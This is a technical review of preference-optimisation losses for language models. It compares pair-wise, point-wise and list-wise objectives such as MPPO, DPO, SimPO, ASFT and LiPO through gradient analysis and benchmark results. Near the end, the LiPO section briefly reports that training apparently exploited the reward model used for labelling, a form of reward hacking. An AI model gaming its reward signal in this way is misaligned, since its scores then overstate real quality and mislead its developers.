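These proportions change little during training because average likelihoods stay in a narrow range, between about 0.05 and 0.40 in the training plots for the pair-wise losses.

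Losses in the same row should produce similar models, and their MT-Bench scores are at most 0.32 apart. On Arena-Hard, scores in the first row range from 5.1 to 21.6. That 16.5-point difference roughly indicates how much scores can vary for reasons other than the form of the loss. The best pair-wise loss and the list-wise loss differ by 16.2 points, so their difference isn't clear evidence for either form.

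### Separate or merged comparisons

Pair-MNS and Pair-MNM differ only in where they apply the sigmoid. Both raise p₁ and lower the other three likelihoods, with weights that depend on the gaps between p₁ and the others. If the best answer is 0.1 ahead of each of the others, every comparison has a weight of 0.475 in Pair-MNS and 0.426 in Pair-MNM. The two gradients then point in the same direction and differ in size by about a tenth, and the Adam optimiser removes most of that difference.

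Unequal gaps make little difference to the relative weights of the comparisons. With gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, Pair-MNS gives the three comparisons weights of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.44, while Pair-MNM gives each a weight of 0.40. The form of the loss therefore hardly explains the difference between the Arena-Hard scores of 5.1 and 21.6.

Pair-Single's score of 19.1 makes the low score for Pair-MNS even harder to explain. Pair-Single picks one of the three rejected answers at random, so its gradient is on average exactly one-third of Pair-MNS's. It uses half the answers and has a noisier gradient, which should be a disadvantage if anything.

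The causes are more likely to be outside the formula. The two runs may have used different learning rates, or one may have gone wrong by chance. The problem could also have come from how the models generated their Arena-Hard answers. Meng and colleagues note that Arena-Hard uses greedy decoding by default, while MT-Bench samples at temperatures that depend on the category. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, which would lower its Arena-Hard score but leave its MT-Bench score mostly unchanged. Sample answers from the Pair-MNS model would help test this, but the paper includes none.

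The all-pairs losses are another reason to doubt that merging helps. With evenly spaced gaps of 0.1, Pair-MCS and Pair-MCM both push the four answers in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3, but the separate version, Pair-MCS, scored 14.6 on Arena-Hard and the merged version scored 7.8. Merging therefore coincided with a loss of 6.8 points here and a gain of 16.5 in the other comparison.

The evidence from the training plots is also doubtful, because two sets of plots probably have each other's captions. The loss in the plot labelled Pair-Single falls to about 0.50. With one pair per prompt, that loss requires an average gap of at least 0.43 between the chosen and rejected likelihoods, but the likelihoods plotted beside it range only from about 0.05 to 0.35. Three gaps of about 0.14 in a merged sigmoid would produce the same loss, which suggests that the run was Pair-MNM. If so, the likelihoods that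 were 0.05 higher than Pair-MNS's came from Pair-Single, and the comparison is not evidence about the effect of merging.

The Pair-MNS loss falls to about 1.94, which corresponds to an average gap of about 0.10. If the captions are swapped, Pair-MNM separated the answers more than Pair-MNS did. A higher learning rate or longer training could have caused the greater separation.

Merging does change the scale of the loss. Pair-MNM is the same as

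$$-\log\sigma\big(3\,(p_1-\bar p_l)\big)$$

where p̄ₗ is the mean likelihood of the three rejected answers. The 3 acts as a β, although the loss nominally has none, and it grows with the number of rejected answers. As a result, Pair-MNM concentrates slightly more on prompts where the best answer isn't yet ahead. When every gap is 0.2, its weight is 0.35, compared with 0.45 for each comparison in Pair-MNS.

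Using the mean also has a drawback, since a large lead over two poor answers can hide a mistake on the third. If the likelihoods are 0.30, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, the second-best answer is more likely than the best one, but Pair-MNM treats the prompt as fairly well ordered and gives it a weight of 0.40. Pair-MNS gives the misordered pair a weight of 0.52 and the other two 0.44 each. The effect is small, but it goes against the idea that merging produces a better boundary between the best answer and the rest.

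### Raising the second-best answer

Writing out the six differences in Pair-MCM gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-MCM}}=-\log\sigma(3p_1+p_2-p_3-3p_4)$$

This loss pushes up the second-best answer a third as strongly as the best one, although Xie and colleagues describe it as suppressing the better rejected answers less strongly. This may be why they saw training increase the likelihood of some answers other than the best.

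Making the second-best answer more likely is harmful for some prompts but not others. If four answers have marks of 9, 8, 5 and 2, raising the second is reasonable. If the marks are 9, 4, 3 and 2, doing so trains the model towards a poor answer. The formula treats both prompts alike because it uses only the order of the answers. A model needs to write one good answer, so a loss that raises only the best one could produce better text even if the model learns less about the ranking.

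The scores offer some support for this idea. Pair-Single and Pair-MNM, which lower the second-best answer, have the two highest Arena-Hard scores, while the three losses that use the full order scored 14.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Plackett–Luce theory predicts the reverse, since a full ranking of four answers carries about two and a half times as much information as knowing only which is best. But Pair-MNS also lowers the second-best answer, and it has the lowest Arena-Hard score. On MT-Bench, the losses that lower the second-best answer average 5.99 and those that raise it average 5.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

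Ties may also have hurt the losses that use the full order. GPT-4's marks are coarse, so two of the four answers will often share a mark. Pair-MCS, Pair-MCM and List-MLE then need an arbitrary order for the tied answers, whereas Pair-MNM is affected only by a tie for first place. Xie and colleagues don't say how they handled ties.

### The list-wise loss without a beta

List-MLE was also limited by its use of average likelihoods as scores, because these lie between 0 and 1. When all four likelihoods are equal, the loss is log 24, or about 3.18. Its minimum is about 2.23, when p₁ and p₂ are 1, p₃ is about 0.28 and p₄ is 0. The Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order is therefore at most 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when the model doesn't distinguish between the answers. If the likelihoods stay between 0.05 and 0.40, as in the pair-wise runs, the limit is about 6 per cent.

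Multiplying the likelihoods by a β of 10 would raise that last limit to more than a third. The loss could then give less weight to lists the model already ranks correctly and more to the others. Without a β, it weights every list almost equally, however well the model already ranks it. Xie and colleagues tested only the version without a β, so their result is only weak evidence about list-wise training with a properly scaled score.

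But the restricted scale can't fully explain the result. Pair-Single has a milder form of the same limitation, since the Bradley–Terry probability of its correct order can't exceed 73 per cent, yet it scored 19.1 on Arena-Hard, while Pair-MCM, which can bring its loss almost to zero, scored 7.8.

Another possible cause is how List-MLE distributes its downward push. When the likelihoods are nearly equal, about 93 per cent of it goes to the worst answer, because that answer loses at every stage of the ranking. UltraFeedback's worst answers often come from much weaker models, and making them less likely may do little to help a model choose between two competent answers. A larger β would change this too, by weakening the push on answers that are already much less likely than the others.

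Xie and colleagues say that an order is weak information because it leaves out the strength of each preference. List-MLE does ignore that strength, but so do all five pair-wise losses. Pair-MNM uses even less of the information in the marks than List-MLE, because it depends only on which answer is best.

### Why the point-wise losses differ from the rest

The gradients partly support Xie and colleagues' account of point-wise training. Under Point-CE, the push on an answer's average log-likelihood is (s − p)/(1 − p). With p at 0.25, the stale-bread answers get pushes of +0.87, +0.73, +0.33 and −0.07. Training therefore makes even the mediocre answer more likely, and the poor one only slightly less likely. This resembles further supervised fine-tuning on all four answers, with more weight on the better ones.

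The targets are also unrealistic. A label of 0.9 trains the model to give the answer's tokens a typical probability of 0.9, but the likelihoods in the Point-CE run stayed between about 0.2 and 0.4. A model can't reach 0.9 on ordinary prose unless it has nearly memorised the text.

The gap between good and poor answers narrowed, even though the formula pushes the best answer hardest and should widen the gap. This is probably because the four answers share a topic and much of their wording, so training on one also makes the others more likely. The weaker answers may also be easier to learn because they are simpler.

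Point-CE and Point-MSE push the answers in the same proportions when the likelihoods are equal, and their scores were almost the same on both benchmarks. This agreement makes the point-wise results the most trustworthy in the experiment. On MT-Bench, both models scored at least about 1.3 points below every pair-wise and list-wise model, too large a gap to be due to chance.

On Arena-Hard, however, both scored about four times as high as the SFT model, and higher than Pair-MNS, Pair-MCM and List-MLE. Xie and colleagues' explanation for why point-wise training fell below the SFT model on MT-Bench would also predict a fall on Arena-Hard. Longer answers are one possible cause of the rise, because Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the SimPO model's Arena-Hard answers were 61 per cent longer than those of the same SFT model. But length can't fully explain the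 rise, since their ORPO model's answers were also 46 per cent longer than the SFT model's, and it scored only 10.8.

### Comparison with DPO and SimPO

A separate problem with the comparison is that Xie and colleagues probably took at least three of the Arena-Hard scores for earlier methods from Meng and colleagues, who used an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The scores for SFT, DPO and SimPO (3.3, 15.9 and 23.4) match those in the earlier paper to the decimal, which would be a remarkable coincidence with a different judge. The scores for KTO and ORPO differ by 0.3 and 0.1.

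If so, one judge scored the MPPO models and another scored the models they are compared with. This wouldn't affect comparisons among the eight losses, but it would make small differences from DPO or SimPO hard to interpret. The MT-Bench scores look like new measurements, because all five baselines score 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than in Meng and colleagues' results, as one would expect from a stricter judge.

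Meng and colleagues give 95 per cent confidence intervals on Arena-Hard of 14.1 to 18.1 for DPO and 21.6 to 25.4 for SimPO. Pair-MNM's score of 21.6 equals the lower bound of SimPO's interval and is clearly above DPO's interval. If Pair-MNM's interval is about as wide, its lead of 2.5 points over Pair-Single could be due to chance, but its lead of 5.7 points over DPO probably isn't. However, each interval describes a single trained model and doesn't include variation between training runs.

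On MT-Bench, Pair-MNM leads SimPO by 0.19 and DPO by 0.23, and Xie and colleagues call it the new state of the art. The benchmark has only 160 scored turns. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, their average has a standard error of about 0.2, roughly the size of either lead.

Choosing the best of eight losses also makes the winner look better than it is, because some of its lead will be luck. A fair test would use one set of prompts to choose the loss and another to report its score. Trying eight losses is also a form of tuning, which weakens the contrast Xie and colleagues draw between their single tuned setting and SimPO's extensive tuning.

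### Limits and replication

The experiment used one model, one dataset and lists of four answers. Xie and colleagues report one score for each loss, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. In their limitations section, they mention ListNet and a logistic ranking loss but give no results for either. They call data "sparse" when each prompt has several answers from different models but not a dense set of them, and they acknowledge that they haven't defined where sparse data ends.

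The paper's title describes a method for any number of negative samples, but the experiments cover only one and three. The results for three may not carry over to longer lists, because Pair-MNM's built-in scale grows with the number of rejected answers. If the gap is 0.1 for each rejected answer, Pair-MNM's weight on the prompt falls from 0.43 with three rejected answers to 0.18 with 15. Developers would then need to rescale the loss, which would bring back the setting that MPPO was meant to remove.

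No other group appears to have published a replication of the eight losses. The closest check on Pair-Single comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose SimPER loss uses the same difference in average likelihoods without the sigmoid. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on UltraFeedback pairs and tuned only the learning rate. SimPER's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.2 per cent, compared with 22.0 for SimPO and 18.2 for DPO, and all three scored 7.7 on MT-Bench. The result makes Pair-Single's good performance more believable, but SimPER uses only two answers per prompt, so the comparison doesn't test whether merged, all-pairs or list-wise losses work better.

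*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) is related work but not a replication, because its losses and starting models are different. Its experiments on UltraFeedback include a loss that compares the highest-scoring answer with all the others and a Plackett–Luce loss on the full ranking. The most useful missing experiment, which would also need relatively little compute, is to train Pair-MNS and Pair-MNM several times each at the same learning rates. This would show whether the 16.5-point gap between them is real.

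## Controlled comparisons of point-wise and pair-wise losses

In the MPPO experiment, the point-wise losses came last on MT-Bench, but no loss had a β and each may have had a different learning rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared four pair-wise and four point-wise losses more fairly, starting each from the same model, giving it the same data and tuning it over a similar range of settings. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the pair-wise losses did about five points better on both main benchmarks. Whether the score used a reference model made little difference.

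### The common set-up

In the main experiments, every run began with SFT on UltraChat and continued with 61,135 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from UltraFeedback. The point-wise losses used the same pairs as the pair-wise ones, without GPT-4's scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days, enough for several hundred runs at three to six hours each on eight GPUs.

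The losses differ in both their form and the score they use. DPO, IPO, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO use the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds of the average likelihood, which requires no reference model. SimPO uses the average log-likelihood, which Gorbatovski and colleagues treat as a log-ratio to a uniform reference.

The pair-wise losses are DPO, SimPO, ORPO's preference term and identity preference optimisation (IPO). With s_w and s_l for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

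$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm IPO}=\Big(s_w-s_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

This sets a target margin of 1/(2β) and penalises margins above it as well as below it.

The point-wise losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm ASFT}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm NCA}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}}=-\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l)$$

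$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)+\Big(s_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(s_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

- ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) is ordinary yes-or-no classification. When β is 1, it reduces to −log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l)), which is Xie and colleagues' Point-CE with a label of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one.
- NCA (noise contrastive alignment) pushes the chosen response up until βs_w reaches log 2, or about 0.69, and pushes it back down above that. It always pushes the rejected response down.
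- APO-Zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation, pushes hardest on responses whose score is near zero. The push fades as a score moves away from zero in either direction, even if the response is moving the wrong way.
- Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) sets a target of 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. It also contains a DPO loss, so it isn't strictly point-wise, but at the values of β that worked best the squared terms are thousands of times stronger.

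### Separating fine-tuning and adding a beta

ORPO and ASFT originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested both design choices before comparing the eight losses.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using its chosen responses for the SFT stage. Preference training after a separate SFT stage worked much better for ORPO:

| Training | ORPO: AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO: Arena-Hard | ASFT: AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT: Arena-Hard |
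|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT first, then both terms | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT first, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5 in the same setting, so ORPO roughly matched it without the SFT term. Keeping the SFT term cancelled the benefit of the separate stage. ORPO's poor results in other comparisons, including its 10.7 on Arena-Hard in the MPPO table, may therefore be due more to that term than to the odds ratio.

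Tuning β helped the point-wise loss (ASFT) far more than the pair-wise loss (ORPO). In the main Llama 3.1 8B setting, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO. On a summarisation task, the gains were 43.4 and 7.0 points. The MPPO experiment had no β, so it probably understated how well point-wise training can perform.

### Results on UltraFeedback

The table gives each loss's best result in the search. Kimi K2.5 judged MT-Bench, and versions of GPT-4 judged the other two benchmarks.

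| Loss | Form | 3B: AlpacaEval 2 | 3B: Arena-Hard | 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | 8B: Arena-Hard | 8B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | pair-wise | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | pair-wise | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pair-wise | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pair-wise | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
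| APO-Zero | point-wise | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | point-wise | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | point-wise | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | point-wise | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

With the 8B model, every pair-wise loss beat every point-wise loss on all three benchmarks. Some differences are small. On Arena-Hard, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for DPO (17.1 to 20.8) and APO-Zero (15.5 to 19.1) overlap, so the evidence for a pair-wise advantage comes mainly from the pattern across the eight losses.

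Gorbatovski and colleagues tested that pattern with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, and the test counts how many splits give a difference at least as large as the real one. At 8B, only the real split did, which gives p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value this test can produce. The result was the same on all four measures, the fourth being AlpacaEval 2's win rate without the length correction. However, all four measures score the same trained models, so they don't confirm the result independently.

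The 3B results were mixed. The test gave p = 0.014 for both Arena-Hard and the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 0.057 for the length-controlled rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench. Even where the groups' scores did not overlap, the average gap was only about 1.5 points.

Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, showed the same split between point-wise and pair-wise losses as Llama 8B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But the pair-wise losses also differed from one another. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3, IPO 15.9 and the point-wise Cal-DPO 12.7, so the gap between the two pair-wise losses was twice the gap between IPO and Cal-DPO.

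### How fair was the tuning?

Comparing each loss's best run favours losses with more runs, because the best score is partly luck. This probably didn't help the pair-wise losses. In the main 8B search, SimPO was tried with seven values of β and one learning rate, while NCA was tried with nine values of β and four learning rates. The gap also remains when each loss's three best settings are averaged. The lowest pair-wise win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 25.7 per cent, and the highest point-wise one was 22.8 per cent.

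The range of learning rates is a bigger concern. At 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tested, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so better settings for any of these five losses may lie outside the range. Testing lower rates for the point-wise losses would show whether some of the five-point gap is due to too high a learning rate.

KTO, the best-known point-wise method, was not among the eight losses. Its baseline changes during training, so the results for the other four point-wise losses may not apply to it.

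### Summaries and mathematics

The form of the loss mattered little on an easier task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare 500 of its summaries with reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6 per cent of comparisons. Preference training with seven of the eight losses raised this to between 90.2 and 92.6 per cent. The point-wise APO-Zero scored highest, and the eighth loss, ASFT, reached 87.2 per cent. With 500 summaries, the top seven win rates each have a standard error of just over one point, so their order means little.

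Testing on mathematics avoids the problem of model judges, because a program can check the final answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions. They averaged the percentage of correct answers over six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to the AIME competition.

At 7B, the scores of the pair-wise and point-wise losses overlapped. SimPO, a pair-wise loss, scored 28.9, below the point-wise Cal-DPO at 29.4. At 14B, all the pair-wise losses scored higher than the point-wise ones, with scores of 31.5 to 32.8 compared with 30.8 to 31.0.

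The gap between pair-wise and point-wise losses at 14B came mostly from problems of medium difficulty. On GSM8K, the easiest set, Cal-DPO had the highest score, 87.6. On MATH500, the original four pair-wise losses scored 54 to 55 and the point-wise ones 50 to 51. Every model solved less than 3 per cent of the AIME problems, so scores on those sets could differ little.

These runs also include the study's cleanest comparisons, which keep the score the same and change only the form of the loss. Besides log-odds, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried AlphaPO's reward and a forward-KL score, which is −β times the ratio of the reference model's probability for a response to the policy's.

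| Score | 7B: pair-wise | 7B: point-wise | 14B: pair-wise | 14B: point-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO's reward | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pair-wise form did better in all six comparisons, though by less than a point at 7B. The averages cover four random seeds, but these seem to be seeds for generating answers and not for training, so the averages don't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

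### The choice of score

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the form of the loss matters most and the score is secondary. Their results support this for the usual scores. At 8B, the pair-wise losses averaged 27.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with a reference model (DPO and IPO) and 28.0 per cent without one (SimPO and ORPO), while the point-wise losses with a reference model averaged 23.2 per cent.

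The choice of score is secondary only among scores that already work well. At 14B, the pair-wise loss with the forward-KL score did worse than every point-wise loss with another score.

On Arena-Hard, SimPO and ORPO led DPO and IPO by about two points. Longer answers may account for some of this lead, since Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO and ORPO did better relative to DPO and IPO without length correction than with it. ORPO's uncorrected win rate was 28.6 per cent and DPO's was 23.7 per cent, but their corrected rates were only 1.4 points apart.

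The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT average over tokens, while the other five losses sum over them, because Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each method's original treatment of length. Averaging could therefore offset an effect of the reference model.

The reference model seemed to help when the model had received very little SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven starting models on 1 to 100 per cent of UltraChat's 207,865 conversations. With about 10 per cent of the data, the losses reached at least 95 per cent of their full-data scores. With 1 to 5 per cent, DPO and IPO did better than the rest. At 3 per cent, ASFT overtook SimPO and ORPO.

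One possible reason is that a barely fine-tuned model's likelihoods are a poor guide to the quality of a response, and a reference-free score uses them directly, whereas DPO's score starts at zero. But Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings that worked best after full SFT, so the reference-free losses may only have needed different settings. They also found that models trained with a reference were generally less likely to get worse as the learning rate rose relative to β, although the best achievable scores were about the same with or without one.

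### Why point-wise losses might do worse

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap in terms of the average score that a model gives to the responses for one prompt. A pair-wise loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not push this average up or down, whereas a point-wise loss usually does.

ASFT with β = 1 pushes the chosen response's log-odds up with strength 1 − p and the rejected response's down with strength p, where p is each response's own average likelihood. If both responses have a likelihood of 0.3, the pushes are 0.7 up and 0.3 down, so on balance training raises both. If both are at 0.8, it lowers both. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that making these adjustments for every prompt takes up capacity that the model could have used to rank harder pairs.

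Some algebra supports the idea that the average is what matters. Suppose the chosen response's score is d above the rejected one's. Subtracting the pair's average from both scores leaves d/2 and −d/2, and ASFT's loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d/2)-\log\sigma(\beta d/2)=-2\log\sigma(\beta d/2)$$

This is twice ORPO's preference loss, computed with half the β. ASFT and ORPO therefore differ only in how they treat the average. The 7.4-point gap between them on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard must come from that difference or from tuning and chance.

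The claim about capacity is harder to establish, partly because of the values of β that worked best. The best value for ASFT at 8B was 0.1. With both responses at 0.3, ASFT's pushes on them are in the ratio 0.52 to 0.48, so the net push on their average is slight. The best value for Cal-DPO was 0.0003, which sets log-ratio targets of ±1,667. No response could reach the upper target, since a response with a log-likelihood of −100 can gain at most 100. As long as the log-ratios stay in the low hundreds, Cal-DPO pushes the two responses apart with almost equal and constant force.

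The search therefore selected settings at which the point-wise losses behave much like pair-wise ones. Tuning made the separate target for each response nearly irrelevant, which fits the view that such targets do harm. It also left only a weak incentive to shift the average. That incentive could still matter, because two responses to one prompt share much of their wording and a model can raise or lower both more easily than it can separate them.

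#### The toy experiment

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their explanation on a small artificial problem. Each of 2,000 prompts was a random number x between 0 and 1, with two responses of random quality. For prompts with x below 0.5, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses, which made the prompts differ without changing which response was better. They then trained networks with one hidden layer of one to eight units to score the responses, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

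Without the added 0.9, all the losses ranked the responses equally accurately. With it, the pair-wise losses were more accurate than the point-wise losses when the network had three hidden units. With one unit, the results overlapped, and above four units they converged. The point-wise losses also removed more of the difference between prompts, as the explanation predicts.

Gorbatovski and colleagues liken the smallest network to the 3B model on UltraFeedback, where the task is too hard for either form of loss, and the largest networks to summarisation, where the task is easy for both. The comparison with the smallest network is doubtful because the network receives each response's quality as an input, so a single hidden unit could rank every pair correctly by passing that number through. Any errors with one unit must come from training that failed to find this solution, not from a lack of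 capacity. The point-wise losses need a more complicated function, because the network must also subtract 0.9 for half the prompts. The experiment shows that this extra requirement can reduce accuracy in a very small network, but it does not show the same effect in a model with billions of parameters.

#### Evidence from the language models

They also measured how much of the variation in the trained language models' scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. In the 8B models, this share was larger after pair-wise training than after point-wise training, as they had expected. The 3B results were mixed on both UltraFeedback and summarisation. The 8B measurement confirms that point-wise training evens out the average scores of different prompts, but it doesn't show that doing so takes up model capacity.

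The explanation predicts a gap only at intermediate difficulty, but Gorbatovski and colleagues judged difficulty partly from their results. A stronger test would set the difficulty in advance, for instance by predicting the model sizes at which the gap should appear and disappear on one dataset, then training models of many sizes on it. The researchers limit their conclusions to training on fixed datasets of paired responses, as opposed to training in which the policy generates new ones.

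### Labels that don't come in pairs

A pair-wise loss is naturally suited to a fixed set of pairs. Many real datasets instead contain single responses rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often with far more of one rating than the other. A pair-wise loss can't use a response that isn't paired with another.

DPO itself contains a point-wise part, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use to handle such data. For a single pair, with Δ for β times the difference in log-ratio, DPO's loss splits exactly in two:

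$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)=-\frac{\Delta}{2}-\frac12\big(\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big)$$

The first term raises the log-ratio of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each separately. The rest of the loss is the same whichever response the judge preferred, and it is smallest when Δ is 0, so it pulls the two log-ratios together. The preference labels therefore affect DPO's loss only through the first, point-wise term, which works equally well with unpaired labels.

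PRO keeps this structure but changes both parts. In the first, it subtracts the average label from every label. With one good response for every hundred bad ones, and labels of plus and minus a half, each good response gets a weight of +0.99 and each bad one −0.01, so the two groups balance. The second part, which holds log-ratios together, now also covers a "hyper response" that stands for every response not in the data and has a probability of 1 minus the total for the labelled responses. This ties the overall level of the labelled responses to the reference model, which a loss on differences alone doesn't do. A constant, α, sets the strength of the second part. PRO needs a reference model, and because its second part compares responses, it is only partly point-wise.

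Guo and colleagues tested PRO on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 pairs of dialogue responses. They split the pairs into single responses and discarded 99 per cent of either the good or the bad ones. That would leave a pair-wise loss with about 1,700 complete pairs, while a point-wise loss can use all of the roughly 172,000 responses that remained. They trained Pythia-6.9B on the remaining responses and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives win rates in per cent.

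| Data kept | KTO | PRO, α = 2.5 | PRO, α = 10 | PRO, α = 17.5 | PRO, α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad responses, 1% of good ones | 22.6 | 5.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 | 52.0 |
| All good responses, 1% of bad ones | 48.3 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

Removing nearly all the bad responses did little harm to either method. Removing nearly all the good ones was far worse at first, with both models writing repetitive, meaningless text. A bad response is an example of what to avoid, not of what to write instead, so lowering the probability of many bad responses can shift that probability almost anywhere. A stronger pull towards the reference model solved the problem, but raising β by factors of ten and a hundred did not.

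PRO's best result on the reduced data, 57.2 per cent, is higher than the 53.4 per cent it reached with the full data. Discarding good examples is unlikely to have improved the training set, so the full-data run probably needed a better α too. The comparison with KTO is also uneven, because PRO's α was tuned on the reduced data, while KTO scored 22.6 per cent with the β that had suited the full data.

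Guo and colleagues' results with paired data favour the pair-wise form less clearly than those of Gorbatovski and colleagues. On the full Anthropic-HH data, KTO and NCA clearly beat DPO. They also trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback pairs, trying the same range of β for every method:

| Method | Labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
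| KTO | single responses | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | single responses | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO | pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO | single responses | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

DPO led KTO and NCA by about one point on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on MT-Bench and much worse on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't use IFEval, so their finding may partly reflect their choice of benchmarks. Guo and colleagues were testing their own method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for DPO. Their two PRO runs are a fairer comparison because both versions were their own and used the same data. Breaking the pairs into single labels didn't lower PRO's scores on any of these three benchmarks.

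## Controlled comparisons of pairs and lists, and of the number of responses

A list-wise method may beat DPO because its loss makes better use of a set of responses, or simply because it trains on eight responses per prompt while DPO trains on two. To separate these explanations, we need to compare different losses on the same responses, and the same loss on different numbers of responses.

Three studies make at least one of these comparisons. They suggest that ListMLE does about as well as DPO on all pairs from the same list, except where many responses tie, and that the first few extra responses bring most of the benefit. All three score responses with DPO's log-ratio, so they need a reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice among the usual scores mattered less than the form of the loss. This finding gives some reason to expect similar results without a reference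 model, but it isn't direct evidence.

### Seven losses on the same eight responses

Liu, Qin and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of losses, on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. Their policy, a supervised fine-tuned T5-large with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which they had trained on human preferences, compared each response with the other seven. A response's label was its average probability of winning, so labels ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.5.

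The table shows percentage win rates against the datasets' target responses. One set comes from the T5 reward model that also labelled the data, and the other from PaLM 2, a general language model from Google.

| Loss | Form | TL;DR: reward model | TL;DR: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: reward model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | point-wise | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Cross-entropy | point-wise | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
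| Hinge, all pairs | pair-wise | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Logistic, all pairs (DPO) | pair-wise | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Softmax (ListNet) | list-wise | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| ListMLE | list-wise | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LambdaLoss (LiPO-λ) | list-wise | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

PaLM 2's verdicts are more reliable than the reward model's, because the reward model was used to label the training data and to select which checkpoint to keep from each run. On dialogue, the all-pairs DPO model won 91 per cent of comparisons according to the reward model and 45 per cent according to PaLM 2. A gap that wide suggests that training partly exploited the reward model.

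ListMLE and all-pairs DPO tied on summaries, and their confidence intervals overlapped on dialogue. This result is relevant to PRO (2023), one of the first methods to train a language model on whole rankings, because it uses the ListMLE loss. However, LiPO tested that loss with DPO's log-ratio, while the original PRO used a different score, so the result is better evidence about PRO's loss than about the complete method.

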